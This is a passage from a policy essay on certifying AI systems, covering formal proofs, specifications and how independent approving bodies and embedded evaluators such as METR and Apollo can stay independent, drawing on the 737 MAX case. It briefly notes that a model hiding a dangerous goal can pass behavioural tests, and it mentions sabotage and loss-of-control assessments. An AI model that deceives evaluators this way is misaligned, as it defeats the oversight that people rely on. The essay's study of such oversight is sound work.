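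These replies answer much of the objection about complexity, but they leave important judgements with people. Omohundro's proof would show that the machine obeys the list, but everyone would still have to trust the board that wrote it. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) criticises the whole approach in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that world models and specifications move the problem around without solving it. He would prefer researchers to study the threats directly. Ammann's best answer is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a written world model at least lets others see them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, though it doesn't justify calling the result a guarantee.

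Dickson also doubted that AI would help much with modelling before it became superintelligent, although he expected it to help with proofs. Ammann expects AI to draft models for humans to audit. AI has since improved faster than people in her programme expected, which makes his forecast look too pessimistic. But drafting models faster does not supply missing measurements, and it gives human auditors more to read.

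### Specifications with learned parts

A specification that is easy to read can still be hard to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | Specification | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | The judges' verdicts |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | The words, but not how the AI interprets them |
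| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for a few limited properties | Every term |
| 4 | Formal rules with neural networks defining some terms | The formula, but not the full meaning of those terms |
| 5 | Formal rules written by AI, with humans auditing every part | Every term, given enough auditors |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for safety in general | Every term, though there might be a great many |
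| 7 | A complete description of everything people might want | In principle every term, but nobody knows how to write it |

Level 4 ranks above level 3 because learned terms let a specification cover ideas that are hard to define by hand, but these terms also make the specification harder for the public to audit. Suppose the rule for a grid controller is "the chance that anyone is injured must be below 1 in 10,000", and a neural network decides what counts as an injury. Everyone can read the rule, but its meaning depends on millions of numbers inside the network. A developer could retrain the network to stop counting mild hypothermia as an injury without changing the rule's wording.

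Outsiders could test the network on randomly chosen cases. If it made no mistakes on 3,000 of them, they could be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases. But a controller trained to satisfy the rule may find unusual cases that the sample missed. Dalrymple and colleagues link this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. More training data may not help, because several rules can fit even unlimited data.

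A narrow handwritten rule may therefore be better for public oversight than a broader learned one. A limit on hours without heating, for example, would miss many injuries, but a resident could check what it means and campaign to change it.

### Is the certified system the one that is running?

Dickson's last objection was that a proof may not match the real machine. A buyer can confirm that a proof about a DNA synthesiser is valid without knowing whether the synthesiser on the bench has the circuits described in the proof, or a secret backdoor. Checking an AI system over the internet is harder still, because the user cannot see what is running. Dickson concluded that relying on proofs would require intensive, continuous physical inspections, which AI companies would probably resist and which could create new security risks.

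In reply, Ammann proposed a cryptographic check. The certificate would include a digital fingerprint of the approved software. A secure chip would calculate the fingerprint of the software it had loaded and sign the result with a secret key, so that outsiders could compare the two fingerprints. This would catch a developer that certified one controller and ran another, but it would not show that the controller's sensors work or that its switches connect to the right power lines. Outsiders would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Ammann acknowledged that the hardware must be secure against tampering, and her 2026 thesis still lists the match between a proof and its system as an open problem.

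Access is also a problem for less ambitious checks. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, compared the claims to be verified under AI laws and guidelines with the access that independent evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. Evaluators could mostly test only a model's behaviour. A model that hides a dangerous goal during tests can produce the same results as one without such a goal. Methods that examine a model's internal workings have caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in some experiments, but they require access to those workings. These limits strengthen the case for proofs, which can cover untested inputs, and also show that outsiders need a right of access as well as a good method.

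### Checking a secret system

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a rival that a claim is true without revealing the secret behind it. For example, suppose a government claims it can colour a map with 1,000 borders in three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match.

1. The government shuffles the three colours at random and seals each country's colour in a digital envelope. The rival cannot read the envelopes, and the government can no longer change what is in them.
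2. The rival chooses a border, and the government opens the envelopes for the two countries on either side.
3. If the colours match, the rival has caught a lie. If they differ, the two sides repeat the process with a new shuffle, so the rival never learns the full colouring.

If the government has no valid colouring, each round has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing this. After 10,000 rounds, the chance of it going undetected is at most about 1 in 22,000. Cryptographers can turn the claim "this secret controller has a valid certificate" into a very large puzzle of the same kind, and modern methods need far fewer exchanges.

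Ammann suggests using such proofs to show that a computing centre stayed under an agreed limit, or that a DNA sequence is not on a list of dangerous ones. Companies and governments could then share less of their sensitive information than they would for ordinary safety tests.

A zero-knowledge proof cannot show that the specification is a good one. A government could prove that its controller meets a rule that ignores everyone across the border. A rival government would notice this if the rule were public, but if the rule were secret too, it would learn only that the controller meets some rule.

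Whether to publish the world model is a harder choice. A detailed model of a national grid would help an attacker decide which lines to cut, so a government has good reason to hide it. But outsiders then cannot judge the model's error rate. The government could prove that a respected engineering institute had approved the hidden model, but outsiders would then have to trust the institute. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore more useful to rivals who have already agreed on a rule and a model than to residents who want to question either one.

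### Safe programs that no rulebook admits

Some safe programs would lack certificates even if everyone agreed on the specification. Pérez-Acle (2026) proved this in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* for a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper's rulebook is finite, and every approval must come with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. No such rulebook can admit every safe program and no unsafe one.

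Pérez-Acle's example uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers (10 is 3 + 7). A program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action if it finds an exception. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes any practical test. But the conjecture was still unproved when he wrote, so no gatekeeper could certify the program.

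Proving the conjecture would remove this example, but some safe programs would still be impossible to certify. For any rulebook, someone can write a program that searches for its own certificate and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook allowed a certificate, the program would find it and be unsafe. A reliable rulebook therefore allows none, so the program searches forever and does no harm. Someone could add a special rule to certify this program, but someone could then write another like it for the new rulebook.

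Anyone can prove that a program is unsafe by running it until it performs the forbidden action, but no finite period of good behaviour proves that a program is safe. If the program only has to be safe for a fixed period, the gatekeeper can check by running it for that long. For some programs, though, a gatekeeper that is always right cannot be much faster than that.

Supporters reasonably reply that developers need to certify only systems they have built to be verifiable. Omohundro proposes that the AI supply a proof with each solution and that the gatekeeper block any solution without one. A grid controller, for example, does not need to depend on Goldbach's conjecture. Pérez-Acle's results support this reply. He found that the problem was rare among 2.2 million random programs. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all of those. He also proved that a gatekeeper can do its job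 if it has a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Linux already does something similar, admitting certain extensions only if it can prove them safe.

The drawback is that the gatekeeper rejects some safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's experiments on very small systems, a simple checkable rule admitted 72% of the safe systems with three states but only 47% of those with five. A more sophisticated rule would admit more of the safe systems.

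Separate certificates may also fail to show that systems are safe together. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) argued that AI agents that are safe alone can be unsafe in combination. For example, a grid controller might cut power to a pumping station because its world model assumes that the reservoir is full, when the water company's controller has let the reservoir run low because its model assumes that the pumps always have power. An approving body that considers one application at a time would have to decide which combinations need a joint proof.

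### Refuse, excuse or delay

An approving body would encounter safe systems without certificates far more often than the theorem suggests. Ammann accepts that the approach is poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what particular people do. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates restrict the method to well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible, but call it necessary for advanced AI when arguing that it is important. Another reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work the method could cover. If that fraction is small, a body that requires certificates will regularly have to decide what to do about systems that lack them.

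The approving body could refuse every uncertified system. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, another co-author of the 2024 paper, says that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without them are. This rule is clear and makes most sense where a mistake could be catastrophic, but for a power grid it could lead to more deaths. Suppose mistakes by human operators cause five deaths a year, and long trials suggest that an uncertified AI controller would cause two. If the trials are right, refusing the controller leads to three more deaths a year. The human control room has no certificate either, so the body would be choosing between two unproven systems.

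It could instead exempt some systems from the requirement and rely on tests. Seth and Sankarapu think testing is often adequate when the possible harm is moderate and the claim is specific. But residents would again have to trust the people who interpret the tests, a trust that certificates were supposed to make unnecessary.

An approving body could also delay its decision while the developer looks for a proof, but it may be that nobody knows whether one exists. One of the gatekeepers in Pérez-Acle's analysis can wait forever without reaching a verdict. The body would therefore need a deadline, after which it would have to either refuse the system or excuse it from the proof requirement.

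Pérez-Acle's theorem assumes a given set of programs that the gatekeeper must admit. In practice, someone has to choose that set, as well as the technical format that makes a system verifiable. If the format suits one company's methods, equally safe competitors could fail to get certificates.

These decisions would be more legitimate if the approving body had to follow a published policy, which the affected public could help write along with the risk curve. The policy should exist before the first application arrives, because applicants will pressure whoever judges the open cases. It could require written reasons for every exception and a public register that separates proved systems from those approved by exception. Systems approved by exception could also receive shorter permits, so that their developers would have to return with a proof or better evidence.

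## Whether approving bodies stay independent of developers and states

A published policy on hard cases protects residents only if the body that applies it can refuse a large company or its own government. No guaranteed-safe AI program has run an approving body at scale, so the evidence has to come from bodies that do similar work. The most informative example is probably the body that approves airliners, because it has a very good long-run record and a notorious failure.

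### Boeing employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety requirements for American airliners and approves each design. It delegates much of the checking to "authorised representatives", who act for the FAA but work for the manufacturer. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

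The MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor reading indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly forced the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Boeing treated a false MCAS activation as a less serious failure because it assumed pilots would correct it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents separately from the FAA, found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the simultaneous alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

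An example with invented numbers shows how much depended on that assumption. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once every 100,000 flight hours and one crew in 100 fails to recover. The airline would then lose a plane every 10 million hours, a hundred times the guideline rate. Boeing later made the software compare two sensors. If the sensors fail independently, both would fail in the same hour only once every 10 billion hours, however the crew reacted.

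Boeing had evidence against its assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) found that four authorised representatives knew about this test and that none of them told the FAA. All four worked for Boeing, and four independent representatives would have been less likely to all stay silent. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who answered reported undue pressure.

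Besides problems with delegation, the House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers, who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training MAX crews needed.

The FAA was also slow to withdraw its approval. After the first crash, it estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came 132 days after the first. China and the European Union then grounded the MAX before the United States did, which is some evidence for having several approving bodies. But before the crashes, foreign regulators had mostly relied on the FAA's work, so they provided much less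 protection than the same number of independent reviews would have.

A formal certificate alone would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing could have proved that MCAS was safe if crews always responded within four seconds, and even a rival's proof checker would have accepted the proof, because the false assumption would have been in the world model. Writing that assumption down would still have helped, since a pilots' union or a foreign regulator could have challenged it before anyone died. But neither could have known about Boeing's simulator test of crew response times unless Boeing had been required to disclose it.

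### Certified products still have a good record

Flying has become much safer under this system. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding on commercial flights fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk in the last period was about 39 times lower than in the first, even though the last period includes both MAX crashes.

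Better engines, air traffic control and pilot training also made flying safer, so certification doesn't explain all of the improvement. But manufacturers' employees have done certification work for the FAA for decades, so delegation is at least compatible with rapid improvement. I don't expect AI to match this record automatically. Aviation regulators can correct their rules because crashes are hard to hide and independent investigators publish the causes. A body that approves grid controllers would get similar feedback from blackouts, but one that approves defences against rogue AI might get none until it was too late.

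The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most experience of approving AI one application at a time. Rost (2026) reports in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the agency had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Manufacturers supply the evidence, and FDA staff review it. The FDA publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm, and can order changes or withdraw a device.

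Rost rates six arrangements for governing AI by the same criteria. One is accountability, which requires that an outside body can see what the regulated party does, demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost rates the FDA "strong" on accountability and one step lower, "adequate", on legitimacy. These ratings are one researcher's judgements. Most of the AI medical devices the FDA had authorised were narrow systems that reviewers could still understand, and none was based on generative AI.

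The FDA also has a partial answer to when an update becomes a new system. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with its device, and the agency approves both together. An approving body could do the same for a grid controller, for example by letting the operator retrain the demand forecast every month but requiring new approval for any change to the definition of harm.

### Companies help to write Europe's AI standards

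The EU's AI Act sets broad goals for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. It requires, for example, that the remaining risk be "acceptable", but sets no numerical limit. Technical committees fill in the details by writing harmonised standards. A developer that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the developer also checks its own compliance.

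The committee responsible, JTC 21, belongs to the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 committee members, of whom 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. These shares don't measure influence over the committee's decisions, and the committee needs some of what companies know about AI. But companies can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, which small charities usually can't afford.

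The European Commission has some control over the standards. It requests them, assesses the finished texts before they gain legal effect, and can write "common specifications" itself if the committees fail to produce them.

The standards are late. The Commission requested them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready around the end of 2026. The measures let small groups finish the most delayed drafts, and let a draft that passed its public consultation vote skip the usual final vote. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states later backed those dates.

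Nobody had written standards like these before, so the delay does not prove capture. But it benefits developers, who have longer without binding rules, and the emergency measures give outsiders less time to object. Formal specifications could make both problems worse because so few people can write them. A public body that wants its own draft would need to hire some of those people early.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

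In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. The evaluators cannot approve or refuse anything, but their terms are informative because an approving body would need the same access to evidence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for the evaluation group METR. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and barred evaluators from holding equity in the company they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published a month later, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on considerably different terms.

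| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | OpenAI |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and records, with OpenAI deciding on further requests | Selected models and records, and talks with pre-approved employees |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within preset categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
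| Delaying or blocking publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request a delay, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request a delay, and Apollo needs confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees say |

Anthropic's terms are clearly better for outsiders. The journalist Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that its redaction categories include customer data, privileged legal advice and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides what falls into each category, so the company can still interpret the categories broadly.

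In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, especially for anyone who worries about an AI race, but it meant readers had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Redactions had been less of a problem in March, when METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that those redactions took little away from public understanding.

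METR's access did improve what the public knew. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. Outsiders who saw only the public report could not have known this. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

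OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week pilot is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, similarly complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for such assessments and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

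The most worrying rule covers what Apollo learns in conversation with OpenAI employees. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let it publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule prevents an evaluator from publishing gossip. But under this rule, an evaluator at Boeing who heard about the ten-second simulator test from an engineer would have needed the test records or Boeing's cooperation to publish it.

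Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme, because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. This seems right to me as a view of a first step, but the main weakness of the arrangement is that OpenAI is also free to end it.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with evaluators to that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

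The complaint about staffing has some support. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the assessment for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. That was enough for about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data, but a body that had to approve every important system would need far more people. Hiring them from the AI companies would strengthen its social ties to them.

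### Britain changed its institute's mandate without a vote

Governments can also influence the bodies that test AI. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute inside a government department in November 2023, without legislation. The institute tested advanced models before release when developers agreed to give it access. It had no power to stop a release, and its founding document said it was not a regulator.

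In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Parliament didn't need to vote on the change because it had never voted on the original mandate.

This decision may have been reasonable. The institute had worked on security from the start, a small team has to choose its priorities, and ministers answer to voters. Working without legislation also let Britain start testing models within months, when a statute might have taken years. But people concerned about biased AI had no formal way to contest the decision. If an approving body had the same legal position, a minister could remove a clause about discrimination from its specifications just by announcing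 the change.

In November 2024 Kyle said that the government would legislate to make the institute independent and to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. The government had not introduced the bill when it changed the institute's mandate three months later.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also pressure developers directly. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems.

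Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts and got opposite results, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

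The government had a serious point about legitimacy. Voters did not choose Anthropic, and many people would rather have an elected government decide what its army may do. But the government was also the customer, and it wanted to write the specification that would limit its own use of the system.

A certificate could help with the court's security concern. If the military could check that it was running a fixed version of the model with known properties, it would have less reason to fear that the developer might change the model during an operation. But a certificate would not determine who writes the limits on the model's use. A developer that wanted a clause against mass surveillance could still lose its contract to a competitor that left the clause out.

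An approving body could require the same clause from every supplier, so no company would lose business by insisting on it. But governments often exempt themselves from such rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An approving body with the same exemption would have no authority over the systems most useful for seizing power.

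### Separating the people who write, check and approve

The cases support independence more strongly than any other safeguard an approving body could have. Boeing's representatives were supposed to check Boeing's work, and the result depended on whether they would report bad news about their own employer. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Japan kept its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's operator. Japan then created a separate regulator.

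Separating approving bodies from developers works only if the approving bodies can see the evidence. In December 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and gave the FAA a say in who serves as a manufacturer's representative. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to give the approving body any test result that contradicts their world model, and would protect employees who report such a result, including in conversations the company has not approved.

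The usual argument against separation is that only the manufacturer has enough experts. Formal certificates weaken this argument because the approving body can recheck a proof with little effort. It could then spend its limited staff time on the world model, which is where the MAX certification failed. ARIA, for example, could have given its checking software to an organisation other than the one developing the methods.

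An investigator that had no part in the approval is also valuable. The National Transportation Safety Board could criticise the assumptions behind the Boeing 737 MAX's approval partly because it had not accepted them itself. A similar board for AI could investigate blackouts and near misses, and publish its findings even if they embarrassed the approving body.

### Money is only one kind of dependence

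METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI. These arrangements remove one conflict of interest, but an evaluator still has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that decides whether it can evaluate the company's models again.

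Public money does not guarantee independence either. Congress funded the FAA, and FAA managers still sided with Boeing against their own engineers. The cases therefore support independent funding in addition to a legal right of access, not in place of one. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access.

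Fees can also weaken an approving body's independence, because companies usually want something in return. US drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return agreed to meet deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data. Deadlines protect applicants from being delayed to benefit a competitor, but an approving body should be free to refuse or postpone approval when the deadline arrives.

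The scarce resource in standard-setting is people's time. If committee membership takes one employee one day a week, a charity with five employees gives up 4% of its working time, while a company with 10,000 gives up 0.002%. Paying public-interest members would cost little compared with training an advanced AI model.

### Public reasons, and someone who can see the rest

The cases support publication, with a large exception for secret evidence. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public has an overriding interest in free access to harmonised standards, because they are part of EU law. That reasoning applies more strongly to a safety specification that everyone in a region must live under. The FDA's published summaries are evidence that a regulator can explain its decisions without revealing every trade secret.

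When evidence has to stay secret, evaluators should at least have the right to disclose that it was redacted, as METR did. That disclosure let readers learn that they were missing most of the important evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a comparable right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

Someone independent should also read the full version. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. That is better than giving them only to managers, but the committee is still part of the organisation under assessment. A public regulator or legislative committee would be a safer recipient if it could keep the findings confidential.

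### Appeals, and protection from ministers

The Pentagon dispute is an argument for a right of appeal to the courts, because a court made the government defend its reasons and ruled against it on one of the two designations. The second case shows the limits of this safeguard, since judges tend to defer to governments on national security. Litigation is also too expensive for a family without heating, though Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts at once.

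An approving body therefore needs an easier way for people who are not developers to challenge its decisions. Anyone can petition the FDA to change a decision. The EU gives member states and the European Parliament a formal right to object to harmonised standards, so affected people must persuade a government or a majority of legislators to object for them. If a resident questions the "do nothing" baseline, the approving body should at least answer in writing within a fixed time.

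A legislature should write the approving body's mandate into law to protect the body from ministers. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act is a model. It lets ministers give the Health and Safety Executive general directions, but not tell it how to enforce the law in a particular case. Voters keep control over policy through their representatives, and a minister cannot rescue a favoured company or punish a disfavoured one. A government with a large enough majority could repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public.

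### Expiry dates

The argument for expiry dates is good, but the cases support it less directly. FAA approval of an aircraft design has no end date. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX as a change to a design first approved in 1967, so some parts did not have to meet the newest requirements. Reviewers starting afresh might have examined more closely how the old cockpit presented alarms to the crew.

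Safety engineers generally favour continuing review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how established industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Engineers develop these arguments from the start of a design and revise them until the system is retired. The paper criticises much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. It warns that a safety case done badly becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do.

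AI gives another reason to review more than once. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test just before public release comes too late for some of the worst risks, because a company may already have used the model internally for months. The first approval should therefore come before serious internal use, and later ones should come after important changes as well as at regular intervals.

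An expiry date limits a deployment only if officials are willing to enforce it. After the MAX crashes, Congress gave manufacturers until December 2022 to certify new airliners without a modern system for alerting the crew. Two versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Boeing lobbied for relief, and Congress removed the deadline for them in exchange for other safety improvements. The compromise may have been sensible, but it came from the same pressure that an approving body would face if 10 million people depended on a controller whose permit was about to lapse. Without a tested backup, the body could not credibly refuse to renew the permit.

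Inspectors should have the right to examine an AI system for as long as it runs, even though permission to run it should lapse unless someone renews it. Transluce's access to OpenAI lasts six weeks and Apollo's lasts four months, and OpenAI will decide whether to invite either back for longer. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may hesitate to write a harsh report.
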